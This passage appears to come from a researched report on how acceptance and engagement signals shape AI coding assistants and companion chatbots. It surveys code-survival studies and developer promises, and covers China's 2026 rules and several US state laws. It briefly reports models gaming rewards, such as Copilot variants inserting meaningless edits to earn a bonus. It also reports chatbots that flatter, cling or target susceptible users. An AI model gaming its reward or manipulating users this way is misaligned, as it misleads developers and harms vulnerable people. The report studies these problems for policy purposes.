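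Careful users can miss defects too. If they accept sound code and subtly faulty code equally often, rewarding accepted edits cannot train the model to prefer sound code. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, some faulty programs passed all the human judges' tests. Cursor does not report in its posts how often accepted code contains bugs or security flaws.

Programmers also accept suggestions they don't want to keep in full. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's coding assistant, participants accepted text that only resembled what they had intended to write. One accepted a complete sentence, then deleted more than half of it, leaving "Write a program tha". A rejected suggestion can also be useful if it reminds the programmer of the right function.

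Acceptance can also favour suggestions that are too short. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) cites a finding by Mozannar and colleagues that optimising the acceptance rate leads to shorter and typically less useful suggestions. For example, under Tab's simplified reward, a single line with a 60% chance of acceptance earns 0.35 on average, while a whole function with a 40% chance earns 0.15, even if the function would save much more typing. This may be one reason Cursor's real reward accounts for size.

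*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports how many accepted characters remained after 30 seconds and after five minutes. The results, also the vendor's own, show that the number of acceptances and the amount of retained code can change separately. An asterisk marks changes that remain statistically significant after correcting for the 12 metrics in each test.

| Change tested | Accepted suggestions | Dismissed suggestions | Characters kept after 30 seconds |
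|---|---|---|---|
| One new model replaces two older ones | +2.9% | +12.2% | −13.3%* |
| Same model, but suggestions no longer appear gradually | −10.2%* | +1.9% | −1.3% |
| Same model, but ignored suggestions no longer reappear | −1.5% | −22.4%* | +1.4% |

With the new model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but kept less code. In earlier tests, the team had suspected that programmers were accepting suggestions that started well, then rewriting them because they were incomplete. The other two tests changed only how the editor displayed suggestions, and this changed how often people accepted or dismissed them. A developer who trains a model on acceptance has to separate the effects of the display from the quality of the code.

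The reward for Copilot's suggestions comes from a language model that grades qualities such as correctness and necessity, and from programs that check format. The developers used past acceptances and dismissals to adjust the grader's instructions, so users influence the reward only indirectly.

Models could exploit this reward too. When the developers added a bonus for responses with several edits, models learned to insert meaningless ones, such as trivial comments. Earlier, two candidate models had met the targets in offline benchmarks and A/B tests, but further testing showed that they duplicated code and made edits in the wrong place. The team then collected 19 cases of important behaviour, many based on known failures, to screen later versions before release.

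### Whether accepted code survives

Several years ago, researchers began tracking what happens to code suggestions after users accept them. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) recorded whether accepted Copilot suggestions were still in the file after intervals ranging from 30 seconds to 10 minutes. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) examined a tool that writes scripts for managing computer systems. Returning users accepted 65.9% of 62,099 suggestions, but later deleted 18.2% of the accepted ones and changed at least half of the text in another 6.6%. They therefore kept only about half of all suggestions without major changes.

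Independent evidence over longer periods comes from pull requests, sets of changes that programmers or AI agents propose to a project. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked about 649,000 lines from merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. With each pull request weighted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.83, meaning that at any given time an agent's line was about 17% less likely to be modified than a human's line in the same project. By the end of 2025, people or agents had modified 28% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the humans' lines.

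Other studies have reached different conclusions. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tests whether differences in method explain this, using 88 analyses of the same group's data. Code from agents that work under human supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more analyses than chance would predict. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the result depended on the method. When the researchers compared code across projects, Devin's code was modified sooner in 15 of 22 analyses, but this fell to 3 once they allowed for lines in the same project often changing together.

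These findings are fairly reassuring about merged code, but they are weaker evidence about edits accepted with a single keystroke. Many projects review pull requests before merging them, so the worst code may never enter these studies. The studies also did not compare models trained with and without acceptance as a reward.

Code can also last because nobody has found its defects, and people often modify good code to add features, so studies of later repairs are a useful check. Rahman and colleagues describe a study in which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for verified fixes, within 30 days, to the files a pull request had changed. The odds that a pull request needed such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans. If 10% of human pull requests needed one, about 15% of those from agents would. Xia and Miller also found that agents' code needed more corrections, though it lasted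 about as long as human code. When Rahman and colleagues repeated that analysis on their own data, the result depended on how they classified the reasons for each change.

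## Commitments and laws against engagement as a goal

People who use a chatbot for company or advice can spend more time with it while becoming worse off, and these uses have no equivalent of the tests that accepted code can later fail. Some developers have therefore promised not to optimise for engagement, and lawmakers in China and several US states have restricted how chatbots keep people talking.

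### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* in August 2025, three months after it withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The company wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. But it still tracked whether people returned each day, week or month, as evidence that ChatGPT was useful.

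This policy alone would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because users who tried that version were more likely to return daily. OpenAI also did not break the policy in October 2025, when it set a goal of increasing daily users by 5%. The policy mainly concerns how OpenAI judges its product, and so which version it ships. On training, OpenAI wrote only that it had changed how it used feedback.

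The Model Spec addresses the reward more directly. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the "No other objectives" passage commits the company to optimising responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to decide which time counts as beneficial.

Outsiders could not check either commitment without seeing the parts of the reward, their weights and the figures that decided each launch. They can test behaviour, as De Freitas and colleagues did with responses to users' goodbyes, but such tests don't show whether a reward caused the behaviour. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's internal targets comes from employees and leaked memos.

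Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It states that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. When Anthropic announced the document, it acknowledged that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to it. Anyone can compare Claude's answers with the published text, but an answer that departs from it could be a failure of training rather than a broken promise. Even answers that follow the text don't show which user signals Anthropic trained on or how it chose the model version.

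### China's rules on human-like services

In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued rules on human-like AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the Chinese public continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools fall outside the rules if they do not involve such interaction. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks it unlikely that the rules extend to providers based abroad (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

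Article 10 prohibits a provider from making it a goal of its service to replace people's social contact, control their psychology, or lead them into addiction or dependence. The full text is available in Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The article does not forbid a company to pursue more users, longer chats or higher retention. A provider could still choose between versions of its service by how often users return, and say that dependence was never its goal.

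Article 8 comes closer to banning sycophancy. It prohibits providers from catering to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. The wording seems to require all of these elements, so a regulator might have to show damage to relationships as well as flattery. A separate clause prohibits psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests.

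Under other articles, when a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must prominently remind them that an AI is writing the replies. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must also remind the user how long they have been chatting. Latham & Watkins describe the two-hour reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to all users.

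Article 19 requires providers to offer an easy way to leave. When a user asks to stop, for example by voice or keyword, the provider must end the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This seems to prohibit most of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested, including hinting that there is one more thing to say. An inspector could check compliance by repeating their audit.

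The rules only partly restrict training on conversations. Providers need a user's separate consent, or another legal basis, before they train a model on conversations that contain sensitive personal information. They must also let users delete their chat history. This may keep some of the most intimate conversations out of the training data, but a company can still build a reward model from the rest and use it to score responses to all users. If that reward model has learned from light-hearted chats that people like agreement, it can also reward agreement in a conversation about suicide. Article 11 requires providers to clean, label and inspect their training data, but does not specify whether the labels should record users' approval or experts'.

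Before launching a service or adding related features, providers must send a safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace authority. They must do so again when new technology changes the service significantly, and when they reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers users' ages, how long they use the service, and how the provider processes training data. Officials will therefore see usage figures that Chai and Meta did not publish. But the required contents do not include the metrics providers used to choose which model to release. A company that updates its model every few weeks may also argue that no single update was significant.

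The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harmed someone's life or health. An order to stop registering users or to close the service would hurt a large company more.

Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for unclear definitions and for not specifying well enough whom they regulate. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. This could matter for training, because the company that runs a companion app may not be the one that set the reward for its model. They also object that the rules use a single standard to identify vulnerable people, and they suggest taking mental condition into account.

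### State laws in the United States

The first American laws on companion chatbots were about disclosure and suicide prevention, and a company could comply with them in full while still training its chatbot to maximise conversation length. New York's law has applied since November 2025 and requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to respond to signs of self-harm. California's SB 243 followed in January 2026 with similar duties and extra ones towards users known to be minors. From 2027, it also requires operators to report annually on crisis referrals and safety protocols to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to Davis Polk's *California And New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* (2025) and Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026).

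Several states went further in 2026, mainly to protect children. In May, Colorado prohibited operators from giving minors points or rewards that encourage engagement (Colorado Politics, *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors*, 2026). These rewards are incentives for the user, such as Replika's in-app currency, and are separate from the reward signal in training. Operators must also take reasonable measures against statements that "simulate emotional dependence". The parents of an 18-year-old who died by suicide after using a chatbot opposed the bill, arguing that it gave parents a false sense of safety and let technology companies regulate themselves.

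Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, protects minors from emotionally and financially manipulative content. It also lets individuals sue, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026), so it can be enforced even if the state does not act.

In September, California replaced SB 243's duties towards minors with a stricter law, SB 1119. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) lists its default settings for children: no push notifications, at most one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and no lasting memory of conversations, with some exceptions from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these settings. Under the time limits, a company gains little by making children's sessions longer, but a child who opens the app for ten minutes every day still counts as a daily user. Restricting memory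 may also make it harder for a model to target susceptible users, which the models trained by Williams and colleagues did.

New York passed the broadest of these laws on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits 12 features in chatbots that talk with minors, and operators must treat every user as a minor until they have confirmed that the user is an adult. *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (The Indian Express, 2026) lists among them "flattery or sycophancy", unprompted emotional questions, encouragement to keep secrets or withdraw from others, and the use of personal information from earlier sessions. Operators also may not optimise engagement in ways that override the chatbot's safety guardrails.

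That last clause is one of the few in these laws that concern optimisation itself, but it is unclear what it would forbid. For instance, safety violations rose slightly when Meta began to reward predicted "Love" reactions. If a similar model were offered to teenagers, a prosecutor could argue that engagement had overridden safety, and the company could answer that it had left its separate safety reward unchanged.

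Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of China's rules with the earlier New York and California laws. In Xin's account, the American approach lets users decide how close they become to a chatbot and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and wants to build values into the design. The newer state laws no longer fit this contrast in how they treat children, but American adults still have little protection beyond reminders and crisis protocols.

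The table shows how the laws' main provisions affect the three routes by which user behaviour can shape a model. A dash means these provisions do not directly restrict the route.

| Law | Reward | Training data | Choice of version |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2026 | Dependence may not be a goal | Separate consent for sensitive conversations | Assessment at launch and after significant changes |
| New York, 2025 | – | – | – |
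| California SB 243 | – | – | – |
| Colorado HB 1263 | – | – | – |
| Washington HB 2225 | – | – | – |
| California SB 1119 | – | – | Risk assessment before a new or substantially modified chatbot is released |
| New York, 2026 | Engagement may not override safety guardrails | Courts can order deletion of unlawfully collected data and models trained on it | – |

A law can influence training indirectly. If a chatbot may not flatter children, its developer has a reason to remove a reward that teaches flattery. New York can seek up to US$25,000 per violation, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026). If a developer had to delete a model, that would cost it much more than a fine.

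### Proving intent and interpreting retention

A ban on pursuing user dependence requires proof of what a company intended, and most of that evidence is in the company's own files. Even those files may not establish intent. Meta openly describes engagement as its primary measure of success, but this does not prove that it wants people to become dependent. Training can also make a model clingy because clingy responses earned a higher reward, even if no one at the company wanted or noticed this.

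Retention is also ambiguous, because people return to products that help them. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each bring back 50 more people per 1,000, but 40 of the 50 return to the first because it solved their problem, while 40 return to the second because they find it hard to stop. An A/B test would show the same gain for both. A law against measuring retention would also prevent developers from using it to detect worse versions, as GitHub's developers do for Copilot.

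One response is to regulate what a chatbot does, whatever its developer intended. Inspectors can check time limits, notifications and exits from an ordinary account. Compliance is harder to check when a law covers the content of conversations. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several categories in New York's law are broad or undefined. She asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. For example, a chatbot tutor's praise for a child's correct answer is sycophantic only if it praises every answer, and a single reply may not show whether it does. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group, also complained of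 "vague language" and warned against cutting children off from tools that help them learn.

Lawmakers could instead require companies to record the parts of the reward, their weights and the metrics behind each release, and to show these records to an auditor. The records would show whether a company had rewarded continued conversation or released a version despite warnings, though they would not reveal anyone's motives. California now requires independent audits of whether chatbot developers have complied with its child-safety law. An auditor examining how a developer assessed and reduced the risks might look at the reward, though the law's main duties do not mention it.

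Better measurement could remove some of the ambiguity of retention. In the example above, the company could wait a few weeks, then ask a random sample of people in each group whether they had done what they came for and whether they wished they used the chatbot less. Some dependent users would say they were content, so it would also help to ask about sleep and contact with friends. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but gave no details of the measure.

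### The FTC inquiry and the courts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already asked companies for some of this information. Its inquiry into companion chatbots, announced on 11 September 2025, covers Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how these companies make money from engagement and how they develop their characters, which is relevant to both rewards and release decisions. More than a year later, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings.

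Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, sued Character Technologies and Google, alleging that the Character.ai chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle and to add safety features for users under 18. A trial might have forced them to disclose how they trained the chatbot and what they measured. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Garcia's law firm filed a freedom of information request that same month for the FTC's assessments of harm to children and its communications with AI companies.

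In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under existing consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Such laws could also help enforce developers' voluntary promises, because a company that publicly says it does not optimise for time spent, but secretly does, may be deceiving its customers. The states would still need internal records to prove the secret optimisation.

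The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it has a separate investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that the investigation concerns the risks that increasingly autonomous systems pose to consumers. The agency has not said whether it has found any violations.
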